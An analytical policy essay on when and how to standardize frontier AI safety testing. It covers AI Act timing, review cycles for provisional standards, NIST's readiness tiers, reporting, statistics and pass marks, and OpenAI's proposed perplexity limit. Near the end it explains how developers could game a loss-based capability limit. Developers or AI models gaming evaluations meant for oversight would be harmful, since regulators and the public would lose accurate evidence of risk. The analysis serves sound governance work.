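The Act's rules for general-purpose models weaken the claim that the duties for high-risk systems had to wait. The general-purpose rules began to apply in August 2025, when no harmonised standard for them existed or had been requested. Developers could use the code of practice, and the Commission could not fine them for the first year. The EU could have similarly started the high-risk duties in August 2026, with official guidance and a period without fines. Or it could have postponed only the requirements that need a metric, such as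 accuracy and robustness, and started those on record-keeping and human oversight on time. Companies would still have faced some uncertainty, but the people affected would have had part of the protection, and regulators would have had records from real use to help the committee write its tests.

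## Whether provisional rules are revised on time

CEN and CENELEC have promised to start work on the next versions of their AI standards as soon as they publish the first ones. The case for provisional standards depends on people keeping promises like that. In the illustrative figures used earlier, reviews had to work eight times out of nine for issuing a provisional standard to be as good as waiting.

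Nobody seems to have counted how often the responsible bodies revise provisional safety tests on time. The closest evidence comes from US states that review their own agencies, from the bodies that write technical standards, and from American regulators. Most of it records whether a review happened and what the reviewers decided, but not whether they fixed what was wrong.

### Sunset reviews in US states

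Under a state sunset law, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The deadline is supposed to make legislators evaluate the agency before renewing it. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*.

Between 1976 and 1989, states closed about 13% of the agencies they reviewed, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures figure cited in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* They had closed 325 agencies and boards by January 1989, which implies roughly 2,500 reviews, but 271 of those closures had happened by 1982. In Texas and most other states, the closed agencies were mostly minor. Closures may have slowed because legislators ran out of agencies that nobody would defend, or because they stopped taking the reviews as seriously.

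The other 87% survived, some in a different form. In several states that the Mercatus Center studied, most agencies and statutes continued after their reviews, and legislators changed many of them. The figures don't include the share renewed unchanged, so we can't tell how often a review corrected anything. They also mainly cover agencies. There don't seem to be comparable figures on how often individual laws with sunset clauses lapse, continue unchanged or return with amendments.

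Some legislatures found sunset reviews harder than they expected. Alabama's legislature scheduled so many that it could not seriously evaluate even a small share of the agencies it had to vote on. South Dakota suspended its sunset law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. In *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, March (1982) described a trial-and-error process that involved some mistakes but eventually became cost-effective.

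Texas has a commission for these reviews. The state spent $37 million on it from 1982 to 2013, and the estimated benefit to the state's budget was about $946 million. But Texas typically reviews each agency only once every 12 years. A standards body that gave all its AI tests the same short expiry date could easily end up like Alabama.

### Periodic reviews of technical standards

For decades, ISO's members have voted on every published standard at least once every five years. If a committee doesn't start the review itself, the ballot goes out automatically. According to the OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*, which ISO supplied, members state on the ballot whether the standard is technically sound and whether their country uses it. ISO proposes withdrawing a standard if fewer than five countries use it.

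The ballot is automatic, so nobody can forget a review, but for years many members didn't respond. In May 2016, ISO made voting compulsory for a committee's participating members. ISO also acknowledges that the answers may be wrong if a national body has consulted too few people or the wrong people.

ISO's board looks at statistics on the reviews every June, but the account doesn't include them. The monthly bulletins provide partial information. In December 2025, ISO confirmed about 340 documents for another five years, and about 70% of them had already passed an earlier review unchanged. The oldest dated from 1972. ISO withdrew 29 documents that month and named replacements for seven of them.

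The same bulletin gives some idea of what happens to provisional documents:

- ISO confirmed 23 Technical Specifications, 16 of them for at least the second time. The oldest of the 16 dated from 2009.
- It withdrew two Technical Specifications. A full standard on information security in health care replaced one of them, and the other had no named replacement.
- A Publicly Available Specification from 2014, on ships and marine technology, gave way to a full standard after 11 years, well past the current six-year limit.

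One month is a small sample, and the bulletin doesn't show how many reviews led to a revision, because it lists revised editions together with new standards. ISO's *International Standards in process* provides a bulletin for every month, so someone could follow the Technical Specifications over several years and count how many became full standards. Until then, the bulletin supports only the conclusion that a Technical Specification can easily last more than a decade.

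Confirming an old standard is often the right decision. ISO still lists its standard for ALGOL 60, a programming language from 1960, as confirmed, and that probably harms nobody. But confirming an AI test that no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones would do harm, because people would keep relying on its results.

From May 2027, ISO will replace the five-year review with the stability dates mentioned earlier (ISO, 2026). The new clause, published by JISC/JSA (2026), requires somebody to review each document before its date and recommend whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. An AI committee could set a date much less than five years away. But ISO tells committees to track these dates themselves, so more will depend on how careful each committee is.

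The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, did not follow its own rule for reviewing provisional standards. It publishes most specifications as "Proposed Standards", which engineers are supposed to improve with experience. Its rules required an annual review of any specification that had not reached the top level after two years. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) reported that these reviews had not taken place and that the vast majority of specifications never advanced. The IETF had seen no ill effects from skipping the reviews, so it dropped the requirement.

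This is reassuring about internet protocols but much less so about safety tests. Engineers notice a serious fault in a protocol because computers fail to connect. But when a safety test misses a dangerous ability, the model passes, and people may not find out until the model does damage.

### Reviews that US regulators promised

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered US agencies to re-examine their old rules, but only Bush's 1992 effort left a public account of the results. McCray and colleagues went through a summary of that effort covering nearly 40 agencies and found only eleven items to include in their survey. In 2002 members of the public named 71 rules that needed changing, and the White House budget office picked 23 for the agencies to defend in writing. By 2004 the office had evidently abandoned the exercise.

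Only five of the survey's 32 initiatives counted as planned adaptation. Another six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. Some agencies may have held reviews that left no record, so five in 32 is not an exact success rate, but a written promise to review a rule is still poor evidence that the review will happen.

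The five that qualified covered air pollution, air safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Four involved the National Academies, whose rules prevent sponsors from choosing panel members or approving draft reports. McCray and colleagues note that planned adaptation had come from outside the regulators. Congress, not the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), designed the air pollution reviews and added them as a last-minute detail.

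Even so, EPA kept missing its five-year deadlines. It began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. By 2009 it had completed reviews for all six main pollutants, tightened some limits and relaxed others, and changed the particulate standard three times. McCray and colleagues think a period longer than five years might have been adequate, given the pace of the science.

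In the best American example, the agency revised its rules late, and it revised them partly because outsiders could take it to court. A law that relies on a provisional AI test could give the public the same power by making a named government body responsible for each revision and letting people sue if it misses the deadline. Without these provisions, a deadline may be no firmer than the IETF's.

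### How different designs fail

If a rule has only a review date, the easiest decision is to renew it unchanged. To revise a test, a committee has to find evidence, write new tasks and reach agreement, but it can renew the old test with one vote.

Automatic expiry puts more pressure on people who like the rule as it is, because they need a new decision to keep it. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* explains that it is usually easier to stop something in a legislature than to pass it, so an agency's allies can block reform for years. A sunset date puts the burden of passing something on those allies and lets critics raise issues that would normally die in committee. But expiry also suits a company that wants no test at all.

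A rule that depends on an event works best when nobody can miss the event. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to examine every civil aviation accident, and an air crash is hard to dispute. The board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations for all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. That rate is a little below the eight in nine (89%) needed in the earlier illustration, and it doesn't measure how long the changes took.

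Drug side effects are much harder to recognise. Under the Food and Drug Administration's old system, a busy doctor had to suspect that a drug, rather than the illness, had harmed the patient, question their own choice of treatment and report it. Many had little incentive. After serious side effects of the painkiller Vioxx became public, the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006 that regulators review everything known about each new drug five years after it went on sale, whether or not doctors had reported a problem. It also called for a new organisation to find funding for the studies.

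AI incidents may be more like drug side effects than air crashes, in that their causes can be hard to identify. Even OpenAI needed five days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own test. People can also dispute whether an incident fits the trigger's wording, as with California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A trigger based on test scores avoids most of these disputes if an independent body runs the test and publishes the results. But it can show only that models have become too capable for the test, not what the test fails to measure.

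An expert body that updates a rule continuously can act without waiting for a set date or an accident, but it needs money. The US Food and Nutrition Board used to review recommended nutrient levels about every five years. The National Institutes of Health provided its core funding until 1995. Since then, the board has had to find sponsors for each review, and its 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors, two of them Canadian. The panels that set nutrient requirements for animals had similar trouble. They covered about 30 species, but reviewed the requirements for dogs only three times between 1970 and 2009.

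The other danger is capture, in which the companies affected by a rule gain too much influence over the experts who maintain it. Carmakers may have done this in the European group that worked on road emissions tests. An AI body would be especially vulnerable if it relied on developers for staff, access to models and computing credits. The National Academies' rules on sponsors would help, but they wouldn't increase the number of independent experts where there are few.

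Since these designs fail for different reasons, a provisional AI standard can combine them. A trigger can start a revision when models outgrow a test between reviews, and a fixed review date can bring up problems that no trigger covers. Both still need a funded body to write the replacement.

### A review interval for AI tests

Blind (2007), in *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, found that faster technological change shortens a standard's lifetime, and recommended that standards bodies adapt their maintenance to the technology. For frontier AI, the usual maintenance intervals would have to be much shorter.

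The table shows how much longer the cyber tasks that the best models can complete would get between reviews. It uses AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time and its November 2025 estimate, which implies slower growth.

| Time between revisions | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 years | About 200 times | 23 times |
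| 5 years | About 7,000 times | About 180 times |

Neither trend is likely to hold for five years, but a five-year review would be far too slow even if progress fell well below AISI's estimates.

The right interval between revisions depends on how much harder the new tasks are than those current models can do. Suppose a committee writes tasks up to ten times as long as the best models can complete. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, they will catch up in 4.7 × log₂(10), or about 16 months. If a revision takes six months, the committee has to start the next one within about ten months. With tasks only four times as long, models catch up in a little over nine months, and the committee has to start within about three.

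Those estimates may be generous. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months, and AISI's hardest cyber range lasted less than eight. Harder tasks would last longer, but measuring how long experts take to complete them would also take longer. If the best models can complete a 20-hour task, a task ten times as long would take an expert five weeks of full-time work.

A reasonable rule for tests of this kind would be to let the tasks and the pass mark expire after 12 months, and to check after every major model release whether they need replacing sooner. The committee should start on the next set of tasks as soon as it publishes the current one. The parts of a standard that don't depend on the difficulty of the tasks, such as definitions and rules for reporting results, could probably go three years between reviews, as could a test that only has to show whether a model can carry out one particular attack.

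An ISO committee would struggle to keep to a 12-month cycle, since the new rules give it up to 36 months to get a revision approved. The standard would therefore have to specify the method and leave the test tasks to a separate body, such as a national testing institute, that could change them without a ballot. Euro NCAP has some of this freedom in how it rates cars.

That body would be writing new tasks almost constantly, so a gap in its funding could leave the standard without a working test within a year. When the nutrition panels lost their core funding, the old recommendations at least stayed roughly right for a while. A legislature that requires an AI test should therefore fund several years of task-writing in the same law, or charge developers a fee they can't withhold when they dislike the results.

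## Which parts of AI safety testing are ready to standardize

A committee can standardize some parts of a test without the others. It could decide now what counts as an attempt at a task and what a test report must contain, and leave the tasks and the pass mark to a body that can change them quickly. Whether a standard comes too early depends on which of these parts it fixes.

### NIST's three tiers

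In its 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST sorted topics into three tiers. NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 with only minor editorial changes. It used four criteria:

- Experts and others have identified a well-defined, widely recognised need for an international standard.
- Global involvement would make the standard better, quicker to write or more widely used.
- Having the standard soon would make it much more valuable.
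- The scientific groundwork exists, or researchers can strengthen it enough to support a sound standard.

Only the last criterion concerns the state of the science. NIST applied all four by judgement, without scoring them, and said it might need to reassess the rankings as knowledge improved.

| NIST's tier | Topics most relevant to testing |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, measurement methods and metrics, transparency about systems and data, risk management, incident response |
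| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Test datasets, conformity assessment |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability |

NIST put measurement methods in the top tier, but added that several kinds may need more work before they are standardized. These include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), tests of how AI affects people in realistic settings, measurements of how well safeguards work, and methods for some types of risk, such as risks to safety. Together, these make up much of what a frontier safety test would contain. The methods NIST considered more mature were tests for bias and general methods, such as ways to demonstrate construct validity.

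NIST explains that a topic could enter the top tier if the science supported a standard on at least one part of it. So a committee can't cite the tier as evidence that a cyber test is ready to standardize. If it did, it could easily produce the kind of standard NIST warns about, one written before the science supports it.

Some of the groundwork was also unfinished. The plan cited an ISO/IEC specification still in preparation and an unpublished NIST document, AI 200-2, as examples of research that could support measurement standards. The first public draft of AI 200-2 came out two years later, as NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, which ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests. When the draft came out, NIST was still asking for comments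 on how to define "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification".

Companies have their own reasons to want standards to wait for the science. Business Roundtable, which represents more than 200 chief executives, told NIST in 2024 that standards bodies should not get ahead of the science, "to preserve the capacity for innovation". Its members include some of the largest AI developers, which would have to pass any test that a committee adopted.

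### Vocabulary

Vocabulary is closest to settled, because an ISO/IEC standard already defines basic AI terms. NIST wanted this vocabulary extended to newer ideas such as red-teaming and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

Testers still use different words for the same thing. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide builds on NIST's work, but uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". It also warns that many other people use "benchmark" for what it calls an "evaluation". *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, found that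 terminology differed substantially between evaluations.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that even established standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A model that might earn its developer a large profit therefore has a large risk under ISO 31000 but may have none under Guide 51.

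A committee that chooses a poor term can easily replace it by publishing the new definition alongside the old one, since no test result changes. Replacing a term is harder once a law uses it. California would probably need new legislation to widen what counts as a critical safety incident.

### What a test report must disclose

There is also broad agreement about reporting. The international guide tells evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the version of the test code, the prompts and settings, and whether safeguards were on. They should keep the final score and full logs of what the model did. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) outlines a template for describing models and datasets.

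How a test was run can change what its score means. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in different set-ups. The company serving a model can also affect its score, because some companies run compressed versions that perform worse.

Many developers don't yet follow agreed practices. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers are uneven in their use of model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They distinguish problems where scientists disagree from those where people fail to do what everyone recommends. Waiting for better science may help with the disagreements, but a reporting standard could help now where developers aren't following the recommendations.

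An early reporting standard is more likely to do lasting damage by requiring too little information than by requiring too much. A committee can add fields to the report later, but it can't recover information that nobody recorded, especially after the developer has withdrawn the model. The main exception is information that would help attackers or reveal secret test tasks. Evaluators could give that information to a regulator without publishing it.

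### Statistics

Official guidance consistently recommends that evaluators run tasks several times and report the uncertainty in their results. Only 16% of the benchmark papers in the construct-validity review reported uncertainty when comparing models. The guidance doesn't settle how to calculate it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a NIST report, proposes a family of statistical models that estimate both uncertainty and the difficulty of each task. NIST tried them on results from 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. ExecutiveGov notes that this holds only if the evaluator specifies the statistical model correctly.

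A test score can describe either the tasks in the test or the wider set of tasks they represent. Suppose a model solves the same 60 of 100 tasks every time it takes a test. Its score on those tasks is always 60%, but if they are a random sample of a wider set, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider set it can solve runs from about 50% to 70%. A regulator with a pass mark of 65% needs to know whether the mark applies to the test tasks or the wider set.

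An early standard could require the wrong formula for calculating uncertainty, but this is one of the easiest mistakes to correct, because anyone with access to the evaluators' logs can recalculate the old results if the logs have been kept. A committee could therefore require evaluators to keep logs and report their uncertainty now, and let them choose how to calculate it as long as they explain their method.

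### Test protocols

There is agreement on protocols for only some kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026, introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, for tests that computers run and score. NIST called the draft's contents "preliminary best practices" and said consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". It asked readers which practices were established and which were still emerging. The comment period closed in March, and the international guide still referred readers to the draft in July.

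The international guide also mostly covers capability tests. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much AI helps people do dangerous things. It also doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. Many of its practices would apply to agents, but AISI's cyber ranges would need further rules, such as which tools a model may use and how to isolate it.

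Some of the network's advice would also make a poor fixed rule. Its rule of thumb is that evaluators should typically use 70–80% of the tasks to tune a prompt and save the other 20–30% for the final test, so that the prompt isn't tuned to the tasks that produce the final score. AISI's suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks would then have only 19 to 28 left for the final score. With 25 tasks, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Making these percentages compulsory could therefore make small tests much less informative.

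Making results comparable can also conflict with finding out what each model can do. The guide recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to measure capabilities. A standard that fixed the prompts would make tests easier to repeat, but testers could miss a model's dangerous capabilities.

Established safety standards don't resolve this, because they start by defining a product's purpose and boundaries. Ziosi and colleagues explain that frontier models don't fit this approach well, since their capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools they can use and the systems around them. A protocol written for one intended use could miss the misuse that worries people most.

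Correcting a protocol is harder than correcting a formula. The old logs don't show what a model would have done with a better prompt, so evaluators have to rerun the model, and they may no longer have access to it.

### Datasets, metrics and pass marks

A committee could standardize how testers store dataset tasks, check their quality and record changes before it agrees on the tasks themselves. If a standard named particular tasks, they could become useless within months because they leaked or AI models improved. Like AILuminate, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation hides its official test data from developers. NIST plans to expand the evaluation in four phases, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results because there were so few datasets and tasks.

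Metrics are less settled. NIST acknowledges that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". Even when testers agree on the tasks, the choice of metric can change the result. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt scores about 20% with one attempt per task, but about 89% if testers allow ten independent attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The single-attempt score is a better measure of reliability, and the ten-attempt score is a better measure of what a patient attacker could achieve. Testers could use logs to convert between these two metrics, but not to convert to one that requires different tasks.

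Pass marks are the least ready. NIST placed risk management in its top tier of topics, but still said that organisations needed more foundational work on how to set their risk tolerances. Guide 51 would express the limit in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and a model's score of 50 out of 100 on cyber tasks doesn't measure either. To estimate them, a regulator would also need to know how many people would try to use the model for attacks, how well the targets could defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack would do. Some of that evidence has to come from monitoring models in use, and NIST didn't publish its report on the challenges of doing so until March 2026.

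A pass mark is also the hardest part to undo, because changing it can change which products companies may sell.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. The suggested measure came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay published eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

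Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The figure companies usually compare is its logarithm, which they call loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on for all n tokens. Lower loss means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

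Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards other kinds of training if they used it as a limit.

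Both companies support disclosure and disagree mainly about the metric and the pass mark. A reporting standard could fix two problems with their figures now. Each company measured loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results directly. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second would already be in Pachocki's window, although it is no better at prediction.

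Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so a per-token limit would constrain Anthropic sooner, and each company has a commercial interest in the choice of unit. A per-character limit would remove this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

Neither change would answer Kaplan's first objection. Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,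 almost three years later. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

Gaming is also a realistic worry. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. Kaplan's prediction about reinforcement learning is harder to check because no company has worked under such a limit, but the incentive to game one is clear.

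The pace of progress makes it difficult to choose a number. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Some of the acceleration may be measurement error, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

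Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think a first limit could slow development and give people a standard to improve, and that these benefits would probably outweigh any crowding out. Pachocki acknowledged that loss doesn't measure the effects of later training, and he never proposed using it alone. But a limit on loss would be hard to lift safely. Companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance suddenly when the limit rose or a company broke it.

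Standardizing how companies report loss looks worthwhile now, and the method would be fairly easy to correct later. The evidence for using loss as the main limit on capability is much weaker. A temporary limit might still be useful for slowing development while people look for something better, depending on how urgent the danger is, but staying within the limit would not show that a model is safe.

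### Could unsafe systems comply?

If a committee standardizes only vocabulary, reporting and process, an unsafe system can still comply. A developer could test a model properly, report that it broke into a defended network in every run, record who approved the release, and then release the model. A process standard such as EN 18286 would not prevent the release, because it sets no safety metric. NIST generally prefers standards that focus on outcomes.

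Unsafe systems can comply with a reporting requirement, but they can also comply with a poor pass mark, which gives them a certificate as well. With an honest report, regulators and customers can at least see what happened in the test. A regulator can act on that report without an agreed score, as EPA did when it restricted pesticides before its new tests were ready.

This reply is convincing only if somebody has the power to act and uses it. Developers have often published worrying results and released the model anyway. A law could partly address this by requiring a named authority to respond to each report by a deadline and publish its reasons. It could also require developers to state, before testing begins, which results would stop a release. The international guide already lists it as best practice for evaluators to settle their methods and objectives in advance. A developer could still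 choose a very lax limit, but it couldn't quietly change that limit after seeing the score, and outsiders could compare the limit with those of other companies.

For a few dangers, a regulator may not need a precise metric. If a model breaks into a defended network even once in a properly run test, that shows that it can, and the law could require an individual review before release. Such a rule could take effect well before anyone agrees on a general pass mark. But failed attempts don't show that a model is safe, so a regulator shouldn't certify a model because of them.
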